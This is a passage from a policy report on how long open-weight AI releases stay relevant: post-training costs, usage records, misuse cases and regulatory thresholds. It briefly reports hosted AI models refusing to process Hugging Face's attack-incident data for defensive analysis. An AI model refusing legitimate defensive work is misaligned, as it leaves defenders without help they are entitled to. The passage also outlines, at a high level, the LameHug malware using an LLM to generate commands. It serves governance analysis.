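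### How much work remains and who does it

Improving a released AI model can take a far smaller share of the total work than turning ordinary reactor fuel into weapons-grade uranium, which takes about 31% of the total enrichment work. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about $50 million of computing to train. If fine-tuning a similar model uses 1% of the original training computation, it would cost $500,000. The cheapest methods they found would cost less than $5,000. These shares may be too low for current models, because developers such as Z.ai now do much more post-training.

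Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes how the company switched a large base model to a more efficient way of handling long texts near the end of its training. The switch took about 23 billion tokens, or 0.08% of the 28.5 trillion used to train the base model. It cut the computation for one major part of the model by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. Anyone who could make a similar change to released weights could get more reasoning or more attempts for the same money.

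Improving a model after release can take a lot of human labour as well as computation. One improvement that Davidson and colleagues surveyed took only 0.001% of the original training computation, but people had to judge 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. At five seconds a step, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. Z.ai's practice environments presumably also took a lot of skilled labour. A small group can rent processors for a week much more easily than it can assemble good training tasks for a dozen professions.

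The work needed to reach a dangerous threshold is also harder to predict for a model than for uranium. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget and barely improved its model's hacking ability, while Z.ai's model improved more than the company had planned.

Gains from improving a fixed base model may eventually run out, but nobody has established at what point. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as developers add more improvements for the same task, though they lacked the data to show it. In one project they surveyed, engineers made six successive changes to a small programming model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but nearly all of the gain came from two of the changes, and three of the others slightly lowered the score or left it unchanged.

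GLM-5.3's scores suggest that some skills are harder to add than others. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires a working exploit, it had 70% of Mythos 5's score, and on the six-hour version of ExploitGym it completed just over half as many tasks as Mythos 5. Post-training had brought GLM-5.2's base model up to the level of a leading closed model at finding flaws, the first step of an attack, but not at exploiting them. More of the same training might close the remaining gap, or a better base model might be needed.

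Missing knowledge could also limit how much released weights can be improved. OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected this to hurt the model's performance, but it did about as well as a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut. They infer that an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting the material back. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means that removing the material hadn't made the model much safer.

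The original developers made all of the large post-training gains described above. Z.ai improved the GLM models and Moonshot improved the Kimi models, each with its own training software, data and staff. Outsiders who modify released models often only remove refusals, but there are exceptions, such as the search company Perplexity's research tool. Wallace and colleagues tested this tool, which appears to be DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing added through a scaffold or fine-tuning. A well-funded company or a state agency could probably do more.

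Small groups can build scaffolds and pay for extra attempts more easily than they can post-train a model, but these methods also work with newer releases. A hacker who builds a good scaffold for GLM-5.2 can probably use it with GLM-5.3 after minor changes, and will usually get better results. Small groups also have little reason to attempt expensive post-training while developers keep publishing better models. Someone who wanted to improve GLM-5.2's hacking ability in June 2026 could have spent a great deal on post-training, or waited until the end of August and downloaded GLM-5.3 for free.

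## Records of how long old releases stay in use

Many people drop old releases quickly, as we might expect when anyone can download a newer and usually better model for free. Public discussion of a model usually dies down within two months, and on one large platform even the models with the best user retention lost more than half their users within five months. But a few releases stay popular for years, and the available records leave out most private use.

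### Discussion and downloads

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, where each model has a page for comments and proposed changes. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) covers all of this activity from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% of the 1.1 million models had any comments or proposed changes. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average.

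They also lined up the histories of models with at least 100 days of activity, starting from each model's first comment. Activity rose to an early peak, fell steeply and settled at a low level after about 50 days. Discussion therefore has a half-life of less than 50 days, even for models that people discuss for an unusually long time. Larger communities shrank more consistently than smaller ones. Users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on Macs, moved from each new release to the next and rarely came back.

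Hugging Face (2026) cites this study as evidence that developers need to update their models often to stay relevant. That may be right, but discussion is a poor measure of use. Many of the comments on MLX models came from people who couldn't get a model to run. Once somebody posts a solution, later users can follow it without commenting, so a model with little discussion might be unused or might be working well enough that nobody needs to ask for help.

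Download counts are a closer measure of use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day. They listed the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, for a total of 2,875 different models.

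That list gives a rough measure of turnover. Over 265 weeks, 2,875 models filled its 53,000 weekly places, so each spent about 18 weeks in the top 200 on average. The typical model probably spent less time there, because a few very popular ones can stay for years and raise the average. Together, the 2,875 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's report attributes that share to just 200 models, apparently by mistake, which makes downloads look much more concentrated in a few permanent favourites than they are.

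It is harder to tell how downloads change as a model ages. Models from before 2023 have surprisingly many downloads in the raw counts, but Longpre and colleagues attribute these to old automated software that keeps fetching models without doing anything useful with them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model when its developers test code changes. To exclude such cases, Longpre and colleagues count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

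This filter suits their purpose, which was to compare the popularity of countries and developers. They argue that a better or more efficient version of a model is usually available well within a year. But how soon people move on from a model is close to what we want to find out, and a count that stops after twelve months can't show how many people keep using it for longer. Removing the filter makes old models look too popular.

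Downloads can also fall while use grows. If 1,000 people download a model in its first month, another 500 in the second and another 250 in the third, and all of them keep using it, monthly downloads fall by 75% while the number of users rises from 1,000 to 1,750. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers for five years adds one download to the count, while a badly configured test system could add one every day.

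Hugging Face's counts also miss copies that people share on disks or download from other sites. The people whose use matters most for security have good reasons to get models in these ways.

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) looked at the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Five were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which they reasonably take as a sign of how quickly new models spread. The count is weaker evidence of how quickly old models fall out of use, because it covers a single date and the other five could have been old models or new ones that weren't advanced general-purpose models. The largest models in the top ten were about 400 times the size of the smallest, so they were hardly substitutes for each other.

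Much of the demand for models also appears not to follow the frontier, judging by Hugging Face's figures on size. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few people downloading much bigger models pulled up the mean. Models with hundreds of millions of parameters do jobs such as search, tagging and document processing, and a business that uses one to sort invoices gains little when a new model gets better at mathematics.

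Old weights can also stay in use inside newer models. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen. Many of these are fine-tuned versions or compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. If somebody fine-tunes a two-year-old Qwen model today, the site lists the result as new. Longpre and colleagues therefore credit downloads of an adapted model to the original in some of their analyses.

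Popularity can also keep an old model in use. Remyx AI's *Making Your Weights Great* reports that the company's model SpaceQwen stayed more popular than its successor, SpaceThinker, even though SpaceQwen's page pointed visitors to the better model. Remyx AI thinks people choose models partly by their download counts, which raises those counts further. This is one company's account of its own small models, but the same thing could easily happen with larger ones.

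### Hosted traffic

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of open and closed models run by many companies. Its records show how much people use a model, not just whether they downloaded it. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025.

They grouped a model's users by the month they started and measured how many came back in later months. The best groups they highlight are people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of each were still active in the fifth month. If the groups had shrunk at a constant rate, their half-life would be

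5 × ln 2 / ln(1 / 0.4) = 3.8 months

Aubakirova and colleagues think the users who stay have usually found a model that solves a problem no earlier model could, and then built their systems around it. If so, most of the users who leave would do so early, and the groups would have halved in less than 3.8 months.

Both of those models are closed, and open-weight models did worse on this measure. Every group of users who tried Meta's Llama 4 Maverick left at a similarly high rate. DeepSeek's models were very popular overall but had no stable group of early users. But some people who had stopped using them returned. Among those who started with DeepSeek's R1 in April 2025, the number of active users rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited them better. A temporary price change or fault elsewhere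 might also explain the rise, but either way, people who stop using a model may come back to it.

The half-life for one group of users can differ from the half-life of the whole model, because new users can arrive faster than old ones leave. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together had more than half of all open-model traffic early in the period, but by late 2025 no single open model regularly had more than about a quarter. The investor Tunguz reports that models from MiniMax and Moonshot then took the lead on OpenRouter, before another group of releases changed the order again. These shares and rankings don't show how far the former leaders' traffic fell, because total traffic was growing.

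Total use could be growing fast enough that a model loses much of its share without losing traffic. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, a summary of Mozilla's July 2026 report, use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% in June 2026 alone. If all open-model traffic had grown that much, a model could have lost 47% of its share in a month and still handled as many tokens as before. That loss would matter to a company that cares about market share, but a government that cares about the amount of misuse would see no decline.

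Mozilla's figures for open models as a whole are also inconsistent. Mozilla says they handle roughly a third of real-world AI use, which matches OpenRouter's share for late 2025, but the Open Source Initiative puts the figure at 20% of tokens. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Tom's Hardware. These numbers show strong demand for open models, but they are not evidence of strong demand for old ones.

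OpenRouter probably exaggerates how quickly people abandon models. People use it mainly because it makes switching between models easy, so it likely attracts customers who want to switch. A hospital that has tested one model and installed it on its own server would find switching much harder. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its users and selection of models are limited, and because it gets extra traffic for models that are hard to access elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see models running on people's own machines. This gap particularly affects small models, so their total use may have grown even though their share on OpenRouter fell.

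A model can lose nearly all its users and still keep some for years. In the OpenRouter data, OpenAI's original GPT-4 was still in use at the end of the study, when it was two and a half years old and cost about $34 per million tokens, compared with about $2 for the much better Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 had about 2,000 times as much use, but GPT-4 handled slightly more traffic than the newly released GPT-5 Pro. Aubakirova and colleagues say users reserve expensive models like GPT-4 for their most demanding tasks, but it seems more likely that some of GPT-4's traffic came from old software that nobody had updated.

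### Four documented cases

Total use matters less for governance than whether anyone does something important with an old model. Three known cases involve harmful or military uses of models that were no longer the best available. In a fourth, a company defended itself with a new open-weight model because better closed models did not help.

| Model | Published | Reported use | Age at the time | Better open-weight model by then |
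|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | Abusive imagery, December 2023 | 14 months | Stable Diffusion XL |
| Early Llama models | February and July 2023 | Chinese military research, June 2024 | 11–16 months | Llama 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | Malware in Ukraine, July 2025 | 8 months | DeepSeek's updated R1 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Investigation of an attack, July 2026 | 1 month | None |

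Stable Diffusion 1.5, published by Runway, makes images from written descriptions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection of web images that supplied the model's training data included images of child sexual abuse. It called the model the most popular for generating explicit imagery and urged websites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. By then, offenders were using Stable Diffusion models to make new abusive images.

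Stable Diffusion XL had come out that July and generally made better pictures, but newer models weren't always better at explicit images. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was worse at them because its developers had filtered such images out of its training data. Version 1.5 also ran on an ordinary gaming computer, and hobbyists had made thousands of add-ons for it that didn't work with later versions. An offender who switched would have had to give up some of these add-ons and learn new tools.

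Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people uploaded copies, so the deletion did little to stop downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' figures for models created on the site in the year to August 2025, one copy had 2.4% of downloads and an archive copy had another 1.1%. Together they had more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single model. The copies were counted only because their pages were new, since the model itself was almost three years old.

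Most of those downloads were presumably unrelated to abuse, and some may have been automated. Still, they are the best evidence that a released model can stay popular long after better ones appear. They also show that Longpre and colleagues' filter can count an old model as new.

The military example is weaker evidence. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's leading research institute, had described a chatbot called ChatBIT in a paper that June. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions. Two researchers at a Chinese aviation company with links to the army had separately described using Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare. Meta's licence forbade military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite this as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce.

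Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI. Meta was probably right about ChatBIT itself. The developers had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and they did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Meta had also released the stronger Llama 3 two months before the paper came out, and Chinese companies were publishing good models of their own. Research papers often take a year or more to write and publish, so the researchers may have used an old model because they started before the newer ones appeared. Their choice is therefore weak evidence of what the army would have used for something urgent.

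Ukraine's national cyber response team reported the LameHug malware in July 2025 and linked it with moderate confidence to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. On a victim's computer, LameHug sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which turned them into commands that collected information about the machine and searched for documents.

The Qwen model was only eight months old, but DeepSeek's R1 had received a large update in May and was by then the best open-weight model on general tests. The hackers had little need for R1, because a coding model can easily write a few standard Windows commands. Qwen2.5-Coder was also well known and readily available, and Aubakirova and colleagues credit it with creating the market for medium-sized open models. The hackers may also have written the program months earlier and never changed the model name in its code.

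The LameHug malware reached Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's online service, not through private copies of the weights, so a provider could have blocked the account or stopped serving the model. The hackers could probably then have switched to another model within hours. The release of Qwen2.5-Coder therefore made little difference to what they could do, even though the malware relied on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have been harder for its users to replace.

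In July 2026, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help analyse an attack on its systems. Hosted models refused to process the incident data, presumably because records of an attack can look a lot like requests to carry one out, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

GLM-5.2 was about a month old and still the best open-weight model for hacking tasks, so it isn't an example of an old release staying in use. It is relevant because it was months behind the best closed models, yet they couldn't replace it. Another open model could, such as Kimi K3, whose weights came out later that month, but only for defenders with enough hardware. Closed developers could also reduce defenders' reliance on GLM-5.2 by giving verified defenders access with fewer refusals.

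Hugging Face makes money from hosting open models, so it has an interest in publicising this case. But the problem was real, and other companies could face it. Refusals are a more convincing reason to keep an open model ready than the model's test scores.

### Why people keep an old model

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that there is little research on why people choose particular open models. The cases and usage records suggest that the task matters most. LameHug needed simple commands, and a business may need its invoices sorted. Once a model does such a job reliably, a better one adds little. Over half of open-model traffic in the OpenRouter study was roleplay, such as interactive stories and character games. Someone who likes how a particular model writes a character may have no reason to care about its rank in mathematics. But a criminal who wants to exploit the latest browser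 has a strong reason to upgrade, because an old model might fail completely.

People may prefer a worse model if its safeguards have been removed. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models are popular for roleplay partly because they have fewer content filters. People who want abusive images or help with an attack also need a model that doesn't refuse. If a new model has stronger safeguards, they may stay with an old one until somebody publishes a modified version of the new one. That could happen quickly for a popular text model, but it could take much longer if the developer left the relevant material out of training, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

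Hardware and existing tools make it hard to switch models. The largest new releases need a server that most people don't have, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on a gaming computer. An organisation that moves to a new model may have to test it again, rewrite instructions and replace add-ons. Switching takes little work for an OpenRouter customer but more for someone who has built a product on private hardware. These obstacles should keep some ordinary uses of old models going for years, but a well-funded attacker can probably overcome them.

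Price seems to matter less than one might expect. Among models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Better models tend to cost more, so this comparison between models doesn't show how use would change if one model got cheaper. But a low price alone clearly doesn't keep a model popular. Qwen 2 7B cost about five cents per million tokens and had very little traffic. Price should matter more when a user runs a model thousands of times, for example to search a large program for flaws.

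We can't tell from misuse cases how common these reasons are, because we only hear about the cases somebody notices. We know about ChatBIT because its researchers published their work, and about LameHug because Ukrainian investigators caught it. A careful group that runs an old model on its own computers leaves no comparable record. Researchers and journalists may also pay more attention to models from well-known companies, which would make those models look more important than they are.

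The ages in the table run from a model's release to the date of a report or paper, not to its last use, so they are only lower limits on how long misuse lasts. The LameHug report came out when Qwen2.5-Coder was eight months old, but the hackers could still have been using the model a year later. To measure how misuse declines with age, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used across many incidents, including incidents involving new models.

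## Rules for ageing releases, and the effect of slowing the frontier

Governments can rarely see who is running an old model, so most of their rules apply to developers. Officials can't examine every model closely, so they have to decide which are capable enough to deserve attention. They can set a fixed threshold, which keeps covering a release however old it gets, or raise the threshold as the best models improve, so that older releases eventually fall below it.

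### Where the laws draw the line

The EU's AI Act combines both approaches. Developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. But it also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that stays fixed until the European Commission changes it.

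An ageing release can stay above the compute threshold after it stops meeting the definition. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, which briefly matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024. It is no longer one of the most advanced models, but it is still above the threshold. Meta could argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it would have to make that case to the Commission. Developers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time Llama 3.1-405B will be three years old.

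A fixed threshold for training computation can also miss capable models. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train, and DeepSeek's updated R1 reached the same ECI with 4 × 10^24. The EU's presumption covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is closed, but not the updated R1, which anyone can download.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so an updated model can cross the threshold when its predecessor didn't. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the threshold doesn't change automatically.

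The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the threshold for control would rise as open-weight models improved. The reasoning was that guarding a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one for free. The rule placed no controls on published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so its effectiveness was never tested.

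Any developer in the world could therefore have loosened American export controls by publishing a strong enough model. The threshold could also only have risen, because nobody can withdraw the best open-weight model once people have copied it.

### Computer export controls in the 1990s

The US government had used similar reasoning for computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study that informed the policy, compares the level of computing power below which machines have spread too widely to control with the level a foreign military would need for some important use, such as designing weapons. Controls make sense only for uses that need more power than the uncontrollable machines provide.

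The study measured computing power in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. It estimated the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in 1995 and predicted that it would rise quickly. From early 1996, American companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 Mtops to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India without an individual licence. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000 Mtops, 27 times as high, which means it doubled about every 15 months.

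In 1998 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, criticised the first of these increases. The government had based the new limit on which computers it thought it could no longer control. The GAO found that the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence that these machines were uncontrollable, and that officials hadn't analysed what countries of concern might do with faster computers.

A weapons calculation that needed 5,000 Mtops in 1995 still needed 5,000 in 2002, by which time an ordinary company could buy a machine that could do it. Raising the export limit spared officials from licensing machines that foreigners could get anyway, but it didn't make the calculation less dangerous. The same problem arises with old AI models. A government that exempts them because equivalent ones are easy to get may be right that controlling them is pointless, but it still has to deal with what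 people can do with them.

### How many models each kind of line catches

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. The number of new models covered by each threshold would rise every year. The paper also forecasts that a relative threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest training run so far, would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth.

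The first two forecasts are running totals and the third is a yearly count, so the difference is smaller than it looks. At 15 models a year, the total after four years is 60, which is within the range for the 10^26 line. The relative rule saves more effort later, when the number of new models over a fixed line keeps growing and a regulator might otherwise spend most of its time on models far behind the frontier.

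A regulator with 20 skilled testers gets more from examining one new model that might do something no earlier model could than from examining ten that do what last year's models did. This is the best argument for a threshold that moves with the frontier. Holding back a model also prevents little misuse if everyone who might misuse it already has an equally good one.

But a threshold that moves with the frontier doesn't necessarily track availability. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold rises when a closed developer does a bigger training run, even if nobody can download the result. A criminal who needs to work unobserved gains no new substitute for open-weight models, but an open-weight model that had been just over the threshold would now be exempt. The Diffusion Rule's comparison with the best open-weight model comes closer to measuring availability, but it can also mislead, because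 that model might need a server that most people can't afford.

The argument for a fixed threshold is that some dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, don't depend on how a model ranks against others. Even in hacking, where rank matters more, GLM-5.3 could break into the previous week's version of Firefox when it was months behind the best closed models.

A fixed compute threshold doesn't track a fixed level of danger either. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, a capability that takes 10^25 operations to reach today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two. The EU would have to lower its threshold by two-thirds each year to keep catching the same capability, but raise it to keep catching only the most advanced models. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware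 improve, so that it reflects the state of the art, which could justify a change in either direction.

Computation thresholds also work poorly for models that people improve after release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning often uses less than 1%, so most of it would fall below the threshold, including fine-tuning that makes a model much better at a dangerous task.

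A rule that names the dangerous ability avoids some of these difficulties, and it doesn't lapse when a better model appears. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the draft was still open for public comment. Such a rule requires somebody to test for the ability, and a capable general model can probably write malware and find software flaws whether or not its developer meant it to.

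In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting openness, and recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks, measure the lag between closed and open models, and be ready to restrict access if the evidence called for it. NTIA accepted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a developer had built or released a model that posed it. Monitoring can therefore help officials decide about future releases, but people will already have copies of a released model by the time officials find a problem with it.

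Officials can use the measured lag to estimate when an ability they see in a closed model will become public, but not to decide whether to worry about that ability. A four-month lag calls for no action unless the closed model can do something catastrophic, in which case the work is urgent.

### Developers' own rules

Özcan and colleagues observe that, without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose that developers open models in stages, as evidence of safety accumulates. Government reviews don't provide a common standard either. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones.

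Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks, publishing them after vetted security partners had tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for exploits.

Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough for some testing, but most organisations couldn't have changed their defences in that time. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, the ratio of a model's time horizon to the frontier's falls by only about 8% in two weeks. Commey's formula for a head start, with his illustrative baseline rates, gives defenders a 9% chance of finishing their protection in two weeks, before an adversary finds a substitute, compared with 60% for six months. NTIA quotes research suggesting that serious study of a staged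 release takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

It was also only three days longer than a delay Moonshot AI had made a month earlier, when it launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The announcement mentioned technical work with hosting companies and open-source programmers. AISI and CAISI used the interval to test the model's hacking ability, and NIST published their finding that this ability was well below that of the latest frontier models. If the result had been alarming, the two institutes could have warned people, but Moonshot would still have decided whether to publish the weights.

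Z.ai may also have attached a condition to the weights. A Chinese news report on *GLM-5.3* says companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they offer the model to outside customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as standard MIT, which has no such condition. Even if the condition exists, it affects only a few very large hosts, and a criminal with a private copy would ignore it.

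Moonshot said that with Kimi K3.1 Pro it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed hacking-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments but kept general programming. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified the resulting drop from 90.5% to 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws.

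IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists results that put the published model in context.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | Moonshot's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0 | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4 | 57.1 |
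| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | not given | 85.7 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro meets Moonshot's rule, since all three closed models beat it on ExploitBench. But it scored 20 points higher than GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had thought dangerous enough to delay. It also scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 32.2 according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The filtering made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but people who downloaded it still got a model much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

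Filtering may have lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank among open models on the internal test. The published version didn't beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the unfiltered version would have. That makes Kimi K3.1 Pro less important to someone who can already run DeepSeek's model, at least for the skills this test covers.

Moonshot's rule sets a threshold that rises as closed models improve. GPT-6 Astra scores 100 on ExploitBench, so Moonshot could publish a model that scored 99 without extending the frontier. But only OpenAI's customers can use Astra, and OpenAI can monitor what they do with it. The rule treats a capability as already available once a closed model has it, even though the people most likely to misuse it may still have no access to it.

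Anthropic's stated position is closer to a fixed limit on capabilities. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, quotes the company as backing "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Anthropic didn't sign an open letter in favour of open weights that more than a hundred companies supported in 2026. It sells closed models, so its position would also restrict its competitors, but that doesn't make the position wrong. It is hard to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, and Alexander says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

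### Three kinds of slowdown

A government or a group of companies might deliberately slow the frontier. The effect on weights that are already public depends on who slows down.

Suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months and open-weight models are four months behind. A new open-weight release then starts with half the frontier's time horizon. The table shows how that share changes without a slowdown and with three kinds of slowdown, each starting on the day of the release. The frontier here means the best model at the time, whether its weights are open or closed.

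| Case | Share at release | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| All training stops | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the leading closed developers stop | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Everyone takes twice as long | 50% | 35% | 25% | 18% |

If all training stops, the release stops falling behind. Once developers have published any models they had already finished, no better open-weight model will replace it, so its users have less reason to switch. A halt weakens every way a release can lose importance except better defences.

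The release could even become more capable, since people can improve the software around it without any training. Suppose the frontier model handles 16-hour tasks when training stops and the release handles 8-hour tasks. If better scaffolds doubled the release's time horizon in a year, it would match what the best closed model could do when the halt began. Closed models would presumably improve too, so the release's share might not change. But a government that stopped training just short of a dangerous level could find that published models reached that level anyway, so it would need to stop earlier. A halt that applied only to new base models would need an even bigger margin, because it would still allow post-training, which more than doubled GLM-5.2's ability to exploit flaws.

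If only the leading closed developers stop, open-weight models catch up in four months and then set the frontier. The old release then falls behind as quickly as before, so the stop delays its decline by only four months. Catching up might take longer in practice, because open developers learn from closed models, partly by training on their outputs, and would have no new models to learn from. If their progress slowed to a doubling every eight months, they would need eight months to catch up, and the old release would still have 35% of the frontier's time horizon after a year.

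Moonshot's rule lets it publish models that are better and better at hacking as long as closed models keep improving. If closed models stopped improving, the rule would limit Moonshot to their level. Moonshot would reach that limit within months and would then have to filter its models more heavily, keep them private or abandon the rule. As far as anyone knows, most developers have no such rule and could carry on publishing better hacking models.

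If everyone takes twice as long to make the same progress, the release's share halves every eight months instead of every four. Open models still have half the frontier's time horizon, but their lag grows from four months to eight because each step takes twice as long. Officials who follow NTIA's advice to track the lag, and look at nothing else, might conclude that open models were falling behind and needed less attention, when their position hadn't changed.

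The longer lag does give defenders more time before the next dangerous capability becomes public. Suppose defenders finish their preparations at a constant rate, as Commey assumes, and take five months on average. If the lag grows from four months to eight, their chance of finishing before open models catch up rises from about 55% to 80%. For defenders who take two years on average, it rises from about 15% to 28%.

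This extra time comes only after attackers have the weights that are already out, and slower progress may also delay the tools that would make those weights harmless. In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, if a slowdown meant defenders found 50 flaws instead of 90, attackers using the old model would have 25 usable flaws instead of 5. A slowdown would hurt a hospital that takes a year to install a fix much less, because a lack of better models isn't what causes its delay.

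When an old model can help people make pathogens, slowing the frontier helps mainly if governments use the time for measures that don't need a frontier model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Amodei's extra years and MIRI's halt

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two", and proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. These steps concern what developers do next and would not remove copies of model weights that people have already downloaded.

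The extra time in Amodei's plan implies a rough half-life for released models. At the current pace, the time horizon doubles six times in two years, or once every four months. If the same progress took three years, the time horizon would double every six months, and if it took four years, every eight months. A year-old release would then keep 25% or 35% of its starting share of the frontier, compared with 12.5% now. By this measure, Amodei's plan would make a release matter two to three times as much a year after it came out.

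That calculation assumes that open-weight developers slow down too. If they kept doubling every four months while closed developers doubled every six, they would close a four-month lag in a year. If closed developers doubled every eight months instead, it would take eight months. A deal among American closed developers might therefore gain less time than intended, unless it also covered companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai or those companies slowed down for other reasons, such as a lack of chips.

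The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superhuman AI is likely to cause human extinction, wants to go much further. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. It is mainly a plan to stop new models from appearing. It aims to preserve access to current AI applications, so people could presumably keep running most of the old models.

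Governments would also track AI chips and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. A server big enough to hold Kimi K3 probably has about that much computing power, so inspectors might be able to find out who was running the largest published models. They would find it much harder to detect small models on private machines.

MIRI's proposal deals with improvements to existing weights through a separate ban on post-training runs of more than 10^23 operations. That still leaves a lot of room. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and IT之家 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. A team could therefore train it on

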